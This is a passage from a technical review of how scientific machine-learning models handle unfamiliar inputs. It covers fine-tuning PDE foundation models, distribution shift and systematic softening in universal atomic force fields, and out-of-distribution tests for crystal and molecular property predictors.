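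Herde and colleagues' own results already suggested that shocks would be difficult. One of their 15 tasks involves the instability that develops when a shock crosses the boundary between two fluids. With 128 simulations, the large Poseidon model had an error only about 17% lower than scOT trained from scratch, even though the pre-training data contained the same equations and other examples of shocks.

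### Why developers and later tests disagree

One reason is how closely the new task resembles the pre-training data. Six of Herde and colleagues' tasks use the same equations as Poseidon's pre-training, with new starting states. The other nine add a process, such as gravity, or use a different equation altogether. Splitting the sample-efficiency gains over scOT accordingly gives:

| Equation of the new task | Tasks | Median gain | Range |
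|---|---|---|---|
| In the pre-training data | 6 | About 60 | About 10 to 165 |
| Not in the pre-training data | 9 | About 4 | About 1.3 to 19 |

A gain of 4 is still valuable, and it fits later tests much better than the headline comparison of 20 simulations with 1,024 does. The two networks differ in size, but that affects both rows, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between the rows.

Variety in the pre-training data also seems to matter. Herde and colleagues pre-trained Poseidon on half the data in two separate tests, once dropping simulations at random and once removing three of the six datasets. The model with only three datasets did worse than the other on ten of the 15 tasks and about equally well on four.

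The benefit of pre-training also usually declines as the amount of task data grows. In Poseidon's own evaluation on the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady vibrations, Poseidon needed about 52 simulations to reach a target error and scOT needed about 68. But with 512 simulations, scOT's error was about a third lower than Poseidon's. Chu and colleagues had up to 600 training simulations for each system, and the fracture tests started at 4,000, so neither would show the benefit at 20 simulations. More data should only shrink the advantage of pre-training towards zero, though, so it can't by itself explain why a pre-trained model ends up worse than its control.

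A representation that suits one equation can be a poor starting point for another. *AOT-POT* (2026) reports an experiment with a small version of DPOT and four equations. The researchers added simple layers that transformed the inputs and outputs to make one equation easier to learn, then froze those layers and trained a new network around them on another equation. In the worst case, the error was 46 times higher than without the added layers. Fine-tuning should do much less damage because it normally allows the whole network to change.

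The choice of average makes the disagreement look larger. Herde and colleagues emphasise a median, which doesn't show how little Poseidon gained on its worst tasks. Chu and colleagues report a mean, which one bad result can make negative. Their median gain can't be negative, because fewer than half of the combinations got worse. They also average over 25 conditions, 22 of which are missing from the fine-tuning data. Developers mostly test on the same conditions they fine-tune on, and pre-training helped Poseidon, DPOT and GPhyT most under those conditions.

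Finally, results depend on how researchers adapt a model to a task it was not designed for. In Herde and colleagues' comparison, MPP did worse than even the Fourier neural operator on seven of the 15 tasks, but those tasks provide a single starting frame and MPP is designed for 16. *Walrus* (2025), which presents another foundation model, reports that Poseidon predicted complex systems poorly when it jumped ahead by varying amounts of time, so the researchers fine-tuned it to advance by one fixed step.

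Such choices can change which model looks best. Herde and colleagues found that Poseidon was significantly better than DPOT, but *Neptuna* (2026), a benchmark of flows with bubbles and droplets, found that a fine-tuned DPOT was the most accurate two-dimensional model. A fine-tuned Poseidon did substantially worse than the rest, including scOT, which was presumably trained from scratch.

Another option is to pre-train on data closer to the task. *A Foundation Model for Material Fracture Prediction* (2025) describes a model pre-trained on fracture simulations, which its developers could adapt to new fracture tasks in minutes to hours. However, all of its training simulations pull the material apart, and the developers expect cracks to behave very differently when a load shears or compresses the material.

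## Atomic force fields: new chemistry, large forces and high pressure

A force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. Chemists can calculate both from quantum mechanics, usually with density functional theory (DFT), but the calculations take so much computing time that they are practical only for small systems and short simulated times. A machine-learned force field is a surrogate for DFT. Developers now pre-train "universal" force fields on millions of DFT calculations covering most of the periodic table, and intend them to be used both zero-shot and with fine-tuning.

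### From atoms to forces

The inputs are the element and position of every atom. Most models treat the atoms as the nodes of a graph and link every pair closer than a cutoff distance, such as 6 Å (an ångström, Å, is a tenth of a nanometre). A neural network passes information along the links and computes an energy Eᵢ for each atom. The total energy and the force on atom i are then

E = Σ Eᵢ and Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ

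where rᵢ is the atom's position. The force points in the direction in which the energy falls fastest, and a steeper fall means a stronger force.

A molecular dynamics simulation uses the predicted forces to move the atoms forward in time, typically by about a femtosecond, then computes new forces and repeats. Simulating one nanosecond takes about a million steps. Each prediction affects the structure used for the next, so a small error can push the atoms into an arrangement unlike the training data, where the next error is probably larger. Eventually a molecule may break apart. The average force error on a fixed set of structures doesn't measure this feedback.

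Small energy errors can also ruin predictions of slow processes. An ion hops between sites in a crystal at a rate roughly proportional to exp(−B/kT), where B is the energy barrier between the sites, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If a model's barrier is 0.3 electronvolts (eV) too low, the simulated ion hops about 100,000 times too often at room temperature.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar structure

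Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, distinguish three shifts:

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic features | The elements, their proportions or the number of atoms | From a three-atom molecule to a system of 91 atoms |
| Force size | How strongly the atoms push and pull | Two hydrogen atoms squeezed close together |
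| Connectivity | The pattern of links in the graph | From flat molecules to a tetrahedral one |

All three shifts are covariate shifts as long as the DFT settings stay the same, because the quantum mechanics doesn't change. A shift in force size can also be an output-range shift if the forces are larger than any in training.

Connectivity is the hardest of the three to put a number on. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan use the normalised graph Laplacian,

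L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if atoms i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, D is the diagonal matrix of each atom's number of links, and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of L, known as its spectrum, lie between 0 and 2 and summarise the shape of the graph. The squared spectral distance is the sum of the squared differences between a structure's eigenvalues and the average eigenvalues in the training data.

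Water makes a convenient example. Its hydrogen atoms are each about 0.96 Å from the oxygen and 1.5 Å from each other. With a cutoff of 1.2 Å, the graph is a chain of three atoms, with eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2. With a cutoff of 2 Å, the hydrogens also have a link and the graph is a triangle, with eigenvalues 0, 1.5 and 1.5. The squared spectral distance between the two graphs is

(0 − 0)² + (1 − 1.5)² + (2 − 1.5)² = 0.5

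The molecule is the same in both cases, so part of a connectivity shift can come from the choice of cutoff. The spectrum ignores the elements and the exact bond lengths. When two structures differ in size, the method pads the shorter spectrum with zeros, so the distance partly measures the number of atoms.

### Tests of four large models

Kreiman and Krishnapriyan tested four of the largest openly available force fields:

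| Model | Pre-training structures | Test structures | Shifts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-OFF | 951,000, molecules | 10,000 new molecules | All three |
| JMP | Over 100 million, molecules and catalysts | Held-out molecules | All three |
| MACE-MP | 1.5 million, crystals | Its own training data | Force size |
| EquiformerV2 | Over 100 million, catalysts | Unfamiliar catalysts | Force size |

A structure counted as out-of-distribution if its force size, number of atoms or connectivity was more than one standard deviation from the training average. The tests on crystals and catalysts used only force size, because connectivity varies less in these tightly packed structures. Force errors were two to ten times larger on the out-of-distribution structures.

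The one-standard-deviation rule is loose. If a quantity follows a bell curve, about a third of the training data lies more than one standard deviation from the average. Many of the "out-of-distribution" structures are therefore rare rather than new, and for MACE-MP none were new. Larger forces also tend to bring larger absolute errors even when the percentage error is the same. But that can't be the whole explanation, because MACE-OFF also did worse on molecules with unusually small forces.

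Two of the models had this problem even though they were pre-trained on over 100 million structures. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan argue that the models overfit to the kinds of graph most common in training, and that adding more of the typical structures would not help.

### Correcting a model without new DFT labels

If overfitting is the cause, it may be possible to improve predictions for a new molecule without running DFT on it. The first correction, radius refinement, chooses a cutoff for each new molecule. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan tried ten cutoffs per molecule and kept the one whose graph had the smallest spectral distance from the training data. This takes almost no computing, but it reduced MACE-OFF's average force error on the 10,000 new molecules only from 26.8 to 26.0 meV/Å. Most molecules improved slightly and a few improved a lot.

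The second correction, test-time training, changes the network. It needs a prior, which is an approximate source of energies and forces that takes little compute. The researchers first pre-train the network to reproduce the prior, then freeze its features and train new output layers on DFT data. For a new molecule, they label some of its structures with the prior and update the features until the network fits those labels. The output layers trained on DFT then use the updated features. Freezing the features during DFT training is essential because it makes the DFT predictions depend on the same features that the prior can later adjust.

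Test-time training reduced the average force error of another network, GemNet-T, on unfamiliar molecules from 22.9 to 19.9 meV/Å. Its error on familiar molecules was 12.9 meV/Å, so the method closed about 30% of the gap. The gains on some molecules were much larger. For one phosphorus oxide, the error fell from 748 to 91 meV/Å, and simulations that had broken down after about 18 picoseconds ran for the full 100. When fine-tuned, the updated network matched the error on familiar molecules with 5% of the new data, while the original network needed 50%.

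A harder test used a network trained only on aspirin, benzene and uracil to simulate toluene and naphthalene. With the correction, the simulations were stable and gave accurate distances between atoms, but without it they were unstable even when the time steps were 5,000 times shorter.

The main prior in these experiments does need some DFT labels, however. It is a small model fitted separately to each new molecule, using an average of about 20 labelled structures per molecule across the 10,000 molecules. Fine-tuning the network directly on so few labels would be of little use, since it overfit badly when fine-tuned on 15 structures. Other priors need no new labels but can be much less accurate. One fast approximate method had a force error of about 200 meV/Å on the same molecules, compared with 62 meV/Å for the fitted prior.

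### Forces that are systematically too small

Universal force fields also tend to err in one direction. Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested three early models (M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0) and found that all three tend to underpredict energies and forces. Deng and colleagues call this softening because the simulated material behaves as if its bonds were weaker springs.

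The error appeared in predictions for surfaces, defects, mixtures of oxides and vibrations. For more than 90% of 229 materials, the predicted highest vibration frequency was below the DFT value. For magnesium ions moving along 470 paths through crystals, the predicted barriers were mostly too low, with an average error of 0.30 eV for the best model and 0.49 eV for the worst. Errors of that size make the predicted hopping rates almost useless at room temperature.

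Deng and colleagues attribute softening to the pre-training data. Most of the structures came from relaxations, in which DFT moves the atoms from a reasonable starting guess to the nearest energy minimum. Forces are small near a minimum, so the models had few examples of the large forces further away. A model that another team trained on 89 million structures still softened somewhat, though less. Bigger networks also softened less, so the data may not be the only cause.

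The researchers measured softening by plotting predicted forces against DFT forces and fitting a line, where a slope of 1 means no softening. They did this for 1,000 compounds, using structures from simulations at 1,000 K, and the slope was below 1 for more than 90% of them.

A slope that is too low suggests a very simple repair, which is to multiply the predicted energy by a constant c. Since forces are derivatives of the energy, this multiplies every force by c as well. Deng and colleagues tried it on CHGNet for one compound, a lithium borophosphate:

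| Correction | Slope | Force error (eV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.859 | 0.190 |
| One constant, fitted to one structure | 0.965 | 0.166 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network on ten structures | Not given | 0.125 |

One structure removed most of the softening but only 13% of the error. Over the 1,000 compounds, the best possible scaling constant for each would remove about 15%, which is a lot for a single number but leaves most of the error in place. The preprint's abstract describes one extra data point as an effective remedy. The published version, *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, omits that claim from its abstract and says only that much of the error is systematic and can be corrected efficiently. The ten-structure result is the more useful guide, although it covers only one model and one compound.

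### From ambient pressure to 150 gigapascals

Pressure pushes atoms closer together than they are in most training data. In *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure*, Loew, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) used DFT to relax about 190,000 materials at pressures up to 150 gigapascals (GPa), roughly 1.5 million atmospheres. As pressure rose, the largest distance between an atom and its nearest neighbour fell from nearly 5 Å to 3.3 Å, while the smallest barely changed.

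They tested eight published models and fine-tuned two of them, MatterSim and eSEN, on the new data. They kept all structures of a material in the same part of the split, so the test materials were new to the fine-tuned models. These are some of the average energy errors, in meV per atom:

| Model | 0 GPa | 50 GPa | 100 GPa | 150 GPa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 33.8 | 116.6 | 253.9 | 346.8 |
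| MACE-MPA-0 | 6.9 | 41.1 | 84.2 | 163.5 |
| MatterSim | 11.1 | 40.7 | 60.7 | 76.6 |
| MatterSim, fine-tuned | 73.5 | 21.0 | 26.1 | 31.1 |
| eSEN | 4.1 | 16.5 | 29.2 | 41.7 |
| eSEN, fine-tuned | 24.6 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 32.4 |

Even eSEN, the most accurate published model, had ten times more error at 150 GPa than at ambient pressure. Fine-tuning MatterSim helped from 25 GPa upwards, but fine-tuning eSEN improved its energy predictions only from 100 GPa. At ambient pressure, both fine-tuned models had at least six times the energy error of the originals, which seems too large a loss to call slight, as the researchers do. They attribute the loss to forgetting and expect that mixing some of the old data into the fine-tuning would reduce it. Until someone does that, a researcher studying a range of pressures would do better to keep both versions of the model.

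Volumes were easier to correct. At 150 GPa, fine-tuning reduced the average error in volume from 0.10 to 0.02 Å³ for MatterSim and from 0.06 to 0.02 Å³ for eSEN.

Differences between published models also suggest that accuracy at high pressure depends on the training data. The developers of ORB-v3 had removed randomly distorted and compressed structures from its training set. ORB-v3 predicted volumes most accurately at ambient pressure, but its error was more than four times larger at 150 GPa. MatterSim's training data included simulations at extreme pressures, and its volume predictions became more accurate under compression. The models also differ in other ways, so Loew and colleagues offer the training data only as a likely explanation.

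### What the newest benchmark adds

De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues (2026) make a better-controlled comparison in *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials*. Their benchmark, WBM-MatPES, uses MatPES, a newer and more consistent set of DFT settings. Changing the settings changes the correct energy of the same structure, which is a conditional shift. To avoid this shift, they tested only models trained or fine-tuned on MatPES data. Each model had to relax a structure at a given pressure P and predict its enthalpy, H = E + PV, where E is the energy and V is the volume.

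Five published models had similar errors at 25 GPa, between 56 and 68 meV per atom. At 150 GPa they were very different:

| Model | Mean error (meV/atom) | Median error (meV/atom) | Errors above 1 eV/atom | Volume error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 381 | 261 | 15% | 5% |
| CHGNet | 570 | 334 | 20% | 8% |
| MACE | 1,937 | 202 | 5% | 4% |
| QET | 3,136 | 356 | 40% | 25% |
| TensorNet | 4,976 | 6,392 | 57% | 31% |
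| Tuga-FF, without compressed crystals | 69 | 43 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Tuga-FF, with compressed crystals | 21 | 9 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Accuracy at ambient pressure did not predict this ranking well. Of the four models trained only on MatPES data, TensorNet was the best at ambient pressure and the worst at 150 GPa. It predicts too little resistance to compression, so its crystals collapse. MACE usually predicts nearly the right volume but gives very inaccurate energies for some structures, which is why its mean error is almost ten times its median. The starting structures were already within about 2% of the correct volume, and all five published models made them less accurate on average.

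The most informative comparison is between the two versions of Tuga-FF, the researchers' own model. They share a design and pre-training, but the fine-tuning data for one also included compressed crystals and some other structures. The broader data made no difference to accuracy at ambient pressure, but it cut the error at 150 GPa by more than two-thirds.

The results of De Breuck and colleagues suggest that both training data coverage and model design matter, although they attribute the weakness of current models to coverage alone. The four models trained on the same MatPES data differed by a factor of 13 at 150 GPa. Even without compressed crystals in its fine-tuning data, Tuga-FF had less than a fifth of the error of the best published model. The better version, fine-tuned with compressed crystals, had training data up to 150 GPa, so the test shows only that it can handle new compounds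 at pressures within its training range.

Pre-training on data with different DFT settings seems to have helped only a little. MACE was trained on about 100 times more data than TensorNet, mostly with the older settings, but its error at ambient pressure was only slightly lower, at 37 meV per atom compared with 43. This comparison is only suggestive because the two networks have different designs, but it fits the earlier prediction that pre-training helps little with conditional shift.

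The benchmark doesn't cover surfaces, defects or barriers, so it can't show how much the newest models still soften there. There is reason for caution, because a version of Tuga-FF trained with the older settings predicted energies very well on a standard test (an error of 20 meV per atom) but was only average at predicting how well crystals conduct heat. Heat conduction depends on finer details of how the energy changes as atoms move, which a model can get wrong even when its energies at the minimum are accurate.

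### Fine-tuning for surfaces, and what the model forgets

Atoms at a surface have fewer neighbours than those inside a crystal, and most universal models have been trained on little surface data. In *Fine-Tuning Bulk-oriented Universal Interatomic Potentials for Surfaces*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared a small version of MACE-MP-0 with the same kind of network trained from scratch on surfaces of gold, ruthenium oxide and bismuth vanadate.

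On gold, the zero-shot energy error was 14.8 meV per atom. Fine-tuning on 40 structures reduced it to 4.3. Training from scratch on 2,000 structures gave results similar to or worse than fine-tuning on 40 to 200, so fine-tuning needed at least 10 times fewer structures. Fine-tuning also beat training from scratch on the two oxides whenever both used the same data.

Averages hid an important difference on bismuth vanadate:

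| Model | Typical force error (eV/Å) | Errors above 4 eV/Å |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.42 | 2 |
| From scratch | 0.24 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.17 | 3 |

The network trained from scratch was better than the zero-shot model on average but made more of the huge errors that can ruin a simulation. Its training data contained few very large forces, whereas the pre-training data contained many. The fine-tuning data also had no two gold atoms closer than 2.21 Å. The network trained from scratch gave erratic energies for pairs closer than about 1.8 Å, while the fine-tuned network's energies remained realistic. The theory of pre-training predicts this for inputs missing from the task data.

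The model's zero-shot predictions overestimated many of the smaller forces in bismuth vanadate, so its errors there were not simply softening either. Multiplying all the predicted forces by a constant greater than 1 would have made these overestimates worse.

Ordinary fine-tuning has a serious cost, known as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses accuracy on its original data. A possible remedy is multi-head fine-tuning, which trains the network on the old and new data together, with shared features and a separate output for each dataset. Hwang and colleagues used 2,000 gold structures and 200,000 of the original ones. They then tested the models on bulk crystals, on gold surfaces, and on surfaces of silver, copper, platinum and iridium, which none of the fine-tuning data covered:

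| Model | Bulk energy (meV/atom) | Bulk force (meV/Å) | Gold energy (meV/atom) | Other metals, surface energy (meV/Å²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 11 | 73 | 12 | 27 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 302 | 216 | 1.3 | 88 |
| Multi-head fine-tuning | 27 | 111 | 2.8 | 16 |

(The zero-shot gold error here differs from the 14.8 given earlier, and Hwang and colleagues don't explain why.)

Ordinary fine-tuning on gold made predictions for its neighbours in the periodic table three times worse. *Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, a 2025 tutorial, reports that fine-tuning improves out-of-distribution generalisation in its case studies, so the effect of fine-tuning evidently depends on the new inputs. In the linear theory, fine-tuning leaves the model's response unchanged in directions that the task data don't cover. In a real force field, however, the elements share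 most of the network's weights, so adjusting them for gold can also change the predictions for silver.

The bulk energy error rose 27-fold, while the bulk force error only tripled. Much of the extra energy error may therefore come from a shift in each element's baseline energy, which does not affect forces.

Multi-head fine-tuning avoided most of the forgetting and was the best method for the other metals, though its bulk energy error still more than doubled. It took about 100 times as long to train, and it works poorly if the old and new data were computed with different DFT settings. For simulating only gold surfaces, ordinary fine-tuning is more accurate and takes less compute.

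### When the pre-trained model chooses the training data

Researchers often collect fine-tuning data by running a simulation with the universal model and labelling some of the resulting structures with DFT. The labels are correct, but the structures may not be the ones that matter. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (Wong and Yang, 2026) studied this problem in a liquid mixture of choline chloride and citric acid containing cobalt and lithium ions. The universal model, another version of MACE-MP-0, had been trained only on solid crystals.

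Researchers compared two ways of collecting 50 structures from five nanoseconds of simulation to fine-tune a universal model. In the first, they ran all the simulations with the original model and fine-tuned it once at the end. In the second, they fine-tuned the model after each nanosecond and used the improved version for the next. On 22 independent test structures, the energy error was 21.2 meV per atom before fine-tuning, 10.2 after fine-tuning once and 5.8 after fine-tuning in rounds. After two rounds, with only 21 structures, the model was already more accurate than the one fine-tuned once on all 50.

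The two final models had almost identical force errors, about 0.19 eV/Å, so they would have seemed equally good judged by those errors alone. In a longer simulation, though, the model fine-tuned once produced reactions that should not happen in this liquid: hydrogen atoms left their oxygen atoms and bonded to chlorine. No bonds broke in the simulation with the other model. With only one such simulation per model, it is uncertain how often the reactions would recur.

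Wong and Yang trace the problem to softening. The universal model let oxygen-hydrogen bonds stretch and shrink too freely, so the structures it generated had too wide a range of bond lengths. Fine-tuning tightened the bonds, and the simulation then moved into arrangements the fine-tuning data didn't cover. Collecting data in rounds corrects this because later structures come from a model that already has more realistic bonds.

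They also tested a warning signal that needs no further DFT calculations. It takes a numerical description of each atom's surroundings and measures how poorly the main patterns in the fine-tuning data reproduce it. For the hydrogen atom in the first false reaction, the signal rose sharply as the atom left its oxygen. It fell again when the hydrogen attached to a different oxygen, because bonds between oxygen and hydrogen were common in the fine-tuning data. That attachment was also unphysical.

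## Crystals and molecules: unseen elements and property values beyond the training range

A property predictor takes the structure of a crystal or molecule and returns one number, such as its energy or density. Chemists use these models to screen long lists of candidates for something new. A candidate can be new because it contains an element, or has a type of structure, that the training data lack. It can also have familiar elements and a familiar structure but a more extreme property value than any on record. Researchers simulate the first case by holding out a kind of input from training, and the second by holding out a range of property values. Models have been surprisingly accurate on most of the held-out kinds of input, but much less accurate on held-out ranges of values.

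### Removing one element at a time

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests of the first sort on crystals, using three public databases of DFT calculations with between 76,000 and a million entries each. For each test they removed one group of crystals from the training data, trained a model on the rest and tested it on the removed group. A group could be all the crystals that contain a given element, contain any element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or have a given symmetry.

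They mainly predicted formation energy, the change in energy per atom when a compound forms from its pure elements. The five models they compared included ALIGNN, a graph network that accounts for bond angles, and XGBoost, a tree-based method given 273 hand-designed features.

In tests that removed one element at a time from the Materials Project training data, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements and XGBoost for 68%, even though the remaining data contained no bonds between the missing element and any other atom. Removing a whole row of the periodic table made the task harder, but ALIGNN still had an R² between 0.95 and 0.97 for the fourth, fifth and sixth rows.

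An R² of 0.95 is a lenient standard here, because ALIGNN scored 0.996 on a random split. If the energies in the two test sets are equally spread out, going from 0.996 to 0.95 makes the typical error about 3.5 times as large. The average error on the random split was 0.033 eV per atom. For easy elements such as iron and bismuth, it was still below 0.1 eV per atom, which is accurate enough for a first screening.

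### Why hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen are different

Predictions were much worse for a few nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. R² was negative for hydrogen and fluorine. ALIGNN systematically overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions still correlated with the true values (0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen). A chemist could therefore use it to rank oxygen compounds by energy, but not to estimate their energies.

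To find the source of these errors, Li and colleagues trained a second model to correct the first, then checked which features the corrections relied on. For all three elements, chemical composition mattered much more than the arrangement of the atoms, so these elements seem to follow chemical patterns that the model could not learn from other elements. No simple attribute explains which elements the model fails on. Fluorine is highly electronegative (it attracts electrons strongly), but so are chlorine and bromine, and ALIGNN scored above 0.96 on both.

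The models also ranked differently on the hardest elements, hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. The random forest was the least or second least accurate of the five models on random splits, but the best or second best on these elements. Choosing a model for them by its random-split score would therefore have been a mistake.

### A new symmetry is rarely a new structure

The symmetry tests were even easier. Crystallographers sort crystals into space groups according to the rotations, reflections and translations that leave them unchanged. When Li and colleagues removed one space group at a time, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in every test and above 0.98 in 88% of them.

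A tiny distortion can change a crystal's symmetry group. Stretching a cubic crystal slightly along one axis makes it tetragonal but barely changes the surroundings of its atoms. Removing all cubic crystals from the training data therefore looks like a strict split, but it still allows leakage because close relatives of many of them remain.

Li and colleagues tried to close the gap by grouping crystals by the prototype structure they resemble, regardless of their exact symmetry, and holding out one group at a time. ALIGNN still scored above 0.95 on every group except crystals resembling Heusler alloys, where it scored 0.86.

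### Checking whether a test leaves the training region

Li and colleagues wanted a way to tell real extrapolation from tests that only look new. Their method needs no labels for the test crystals:

1. Take the internal representation that the trained model computes for each crystal (for the tree models, use the hand-designed features).
2. Compress these representations to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
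3. Estimate the density of training crystals at the position of each test crystal.
4. Count the test crystal as outside the training region if the density is below a fixed threshold.

The results varied widely between tests that all count as out-of-distribution in the ordinary sense:

| Crystals removed from training | Share of them inside the training region |
|---|---|
| Any element from the fifth row | 93% |
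| Five or more different elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

The method also separated good predictions from bad ones within a single test. For oxygen, R² was above 0.9 on the few crystals inside the region and close to 0 on the rest. For magnesium, R² was also much lower outside the region than inside.

Other researchers had presented success on crystals with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large networks. Li and colleagues found that ALIGNN's error on these crystals was lower than on a random test set of simpler ones. The pairs and triples of elements in a complex crystal mostly occur in simpler crystals too, so success on complex crystals looks like interpolation.

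Li and colleagues acknowledge that density is only a rough guide to the error on any one crystal. It also depends on how the model represents the data. A model that ignored the elements would represent an oxide the same way as any other crystal with the same geometry, and the check would presumably classify the oxide as familiar.

### More training data can make things worse

More data and longer training reduced the error on tests inside the training region but often increased it for the hard elements. As Li and colleagues increased the number of hydrogen-free training crystals from about 10,000 to about a million on the largest database, ALIGNN's error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold, while its error on hydrogen-free crystals kept falling.

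When the model was trained on only 1% of the hydrogen-free crystals, its errors on hydrogen compounds were centred on zero. With more training data, the errors shifted upwards and spread out, evidently because the model had learned the chemistry of the other elements more thoroughly and was applying it where it doesn't hold. Longer training had a similar effect. When fluorine was missing from the training data, XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose. Its error on familiar crystals kept falling, so monitoring that error alone would not have shown when to stop training.

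### When a new element counts as new

Whether a model can say anything about an unseen element depends on how its inputs describe elements. The simplest description is one-hot encoding, a list with one entry per element, in which the entry for the atom's own element is 1 and all the others are 0. The network's first layer multiplies entry x_k by a vector of weights W_k and adds up the results:

h = Σ x_k W_k

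If fluorine never occurs in training, its entry is always 0. Training then leaves fluorine's weights almost exactly at their starting values, which here are random, just as it left the weight on ice almost unchanged in the earlier logistic regression example. When the network receives its first fluorine compound, it feeds a random vector into layers that were never trained on it.

Describing elements by their attributes avoids this problem. If the entries are electronegativity, atomic radius and position in the periodic table, every element in the training data helps to set every weight. Bromine then lies between chlorine and iodine, and predicting its compounds becomes interpolation. ALIGNN and the tree models use such attributes. The language model in the comparison reads each element's symbol as a separate piece of text, which is much like one-hot encoding. It did well on random splits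 but was the worst model on most of the missing elements.

Networks can learn which elements are similar, but only from examples. *SchNet* (2017) describes a network that learned a vector for each element from crystal energies, with similar vectors for elements in the same column of the periodic table. It could not have learned such a vector for an element missing from the training data. *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction* (Fu, Omee and Hu, 2024) reports that encoding elements by their physical attributes significantly improves out-of-distribution predictions compared with one-hot encoding, especially when the training set is small.

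Zhao and Li (2026), in *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks*, isolated the effect by changing only the encoding in ALIGNN. (Kangming Li also led the earlier crystal tests, so this is not an independent check.) One version received the same vector of zeros for every element and could use only the geometry of the crystal. These are its average errors beside those of one-hot encoding, in eV per atom:

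| Missing element | No element information | One-hot |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Iodine | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Boron | 0.84 | 1.24 |
| Hydrogen | 2.64 | 2.76 |
| Oxygen | 0.92 | 2.83 |
| Fluorine, with chlorine and bromine | 1.05 | 2.83 |

One-hot encoding was worse than no element information in five of the six tests. Attributes usually helped, but the standard ALIGNN encoding, which sorts each attribute into bins, had an error of 1.20 on the fluorine group, higher than with no element information. Zhao and Li also built an encoding from a graph of similarities between elements, which had lower errors than the binned attributes on all six tests. Its worst error was still about 0.95 eV per atom, nearly 30 times ALIGNN's error on a random split in the earlier study, so predictions for the hard elements remained unusable.

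### Ten examples beat a better encoding

Training on a few labelled compounds of the missing element reduced the error far more. Zhao and Li moved such compounds from the test set into the training set and retrained ALIGNN. With two compounds, the error for hydrogen and for the fluorine group fell by more than 75%. With ten, the error was below 0.2 eV per atom for all six elements. The choice of encoding then hardly mattered. For oxygen, the gap between the best and worst of three encodings shrank from 2.50 to 0.05 eV per atom.

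Li and colleagues had suggested that simple linear corrections could remove the systematic errors on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Zhao and Li tested this by fitting a slope and an offset to the same ten compounds. For hydrogen, the correction lowered the error from 1.62 to 0.59, while retraining lowered it to 0.14. The correction helps if retraining is impossible, but scaling clearly doesn't explain all of the model's error on hydrogen.

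Ten DFT calculations take very little computation compared with building the databases these models learn from. For a chemist who wants to explore compounds of one new element, running ten calculations on such compounds is a much better use of time than adding hundreds of thousands of crystals without that element. However, the ten compounds were a random sample of the known ones, and ten very similar compounds might help less.

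### Holding out extreme answers

The second way of holding out data is to select it by property value. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of ten molecular properties. Eight come from QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small molecules with DFT-computed properties. For each QM9 property, they estimated the density of its values and held out the 10% of molecules in the sparsest regions, mostly those with the highest and lowest values. They also set aside a random tenth of the collection, drawn from the remaining molecules, as an in-distribution test.

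Holding out molecules by their property values mainly shifts the output range. The relationship between a molecule and its property stays the same, and a held-out molecule may be built from pieces that appear in the training set. A rule that holds out values where data are sparse can also select them from a gap in the middle of the range, so not every test molecule has a value beyond those in training.

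The held-out molecules come from both ends of the range, which makes the usual R² misleading. Suppose three molecules have true values of 0, 1 and 2, and a model predicts 2, 3 and 2. Three others have true values of 10, 11 and 12, and it predicts 10, 9 and 10. R² over all six is 0.90 because the predictions separate the low group from the high one, but within each group they have no correlation with the true values. Antoniuk and colleagues therefore calculate R² separately for each end and call the average binned R². In this example, binned R² is −3 by the usual formula, or 0 if R² means the squared correlation.

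The published binned values never fall below 0, even for a model with very large errors, so they appear to be squared correlations. If so, the score measures whether a model orders extreme molecules correctly but not whether its predicted values are accurate, so it has to be read alongside the error.

### The S-shaped failure

Plotted against the true values, most models' predictions formed an S-shaped curve that followed the diagonal through the training range and flattened near its ends. The models distinguished extreme molecules from ordinary ones but gave them values close to the largest or smallest in the training data. Neural networks mostly stayed within the training range, although unlike decision trees they can predict values outside it.

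No model did well on every property. The strongest overall was GotenNet, a graph network that uses the three-dimensional positions of the atoms, and on average its error on extreme molecules was three times its error on familiar ones. The average hides large differences between properties:

| Property | Error ratio | Binned R² |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Heat capacity | 1.5 | 0.99 |
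| Gap between electron energy levels | 2.6 | 0.03 |
| Polarisability | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| Crystal density | 5.1 | 0.95 |
| Dipole moment (unevenness of charge) | 6.8 | 0.11 |

The two measures can give different results. GotenNet's density errors grew fivefold, but it still ranked the extreme molecules well, so a chemist could use it to look for the densest material. Its energy gap errors grew only 2.6-fold, but its ranking of the extreme molecules was almost useless.

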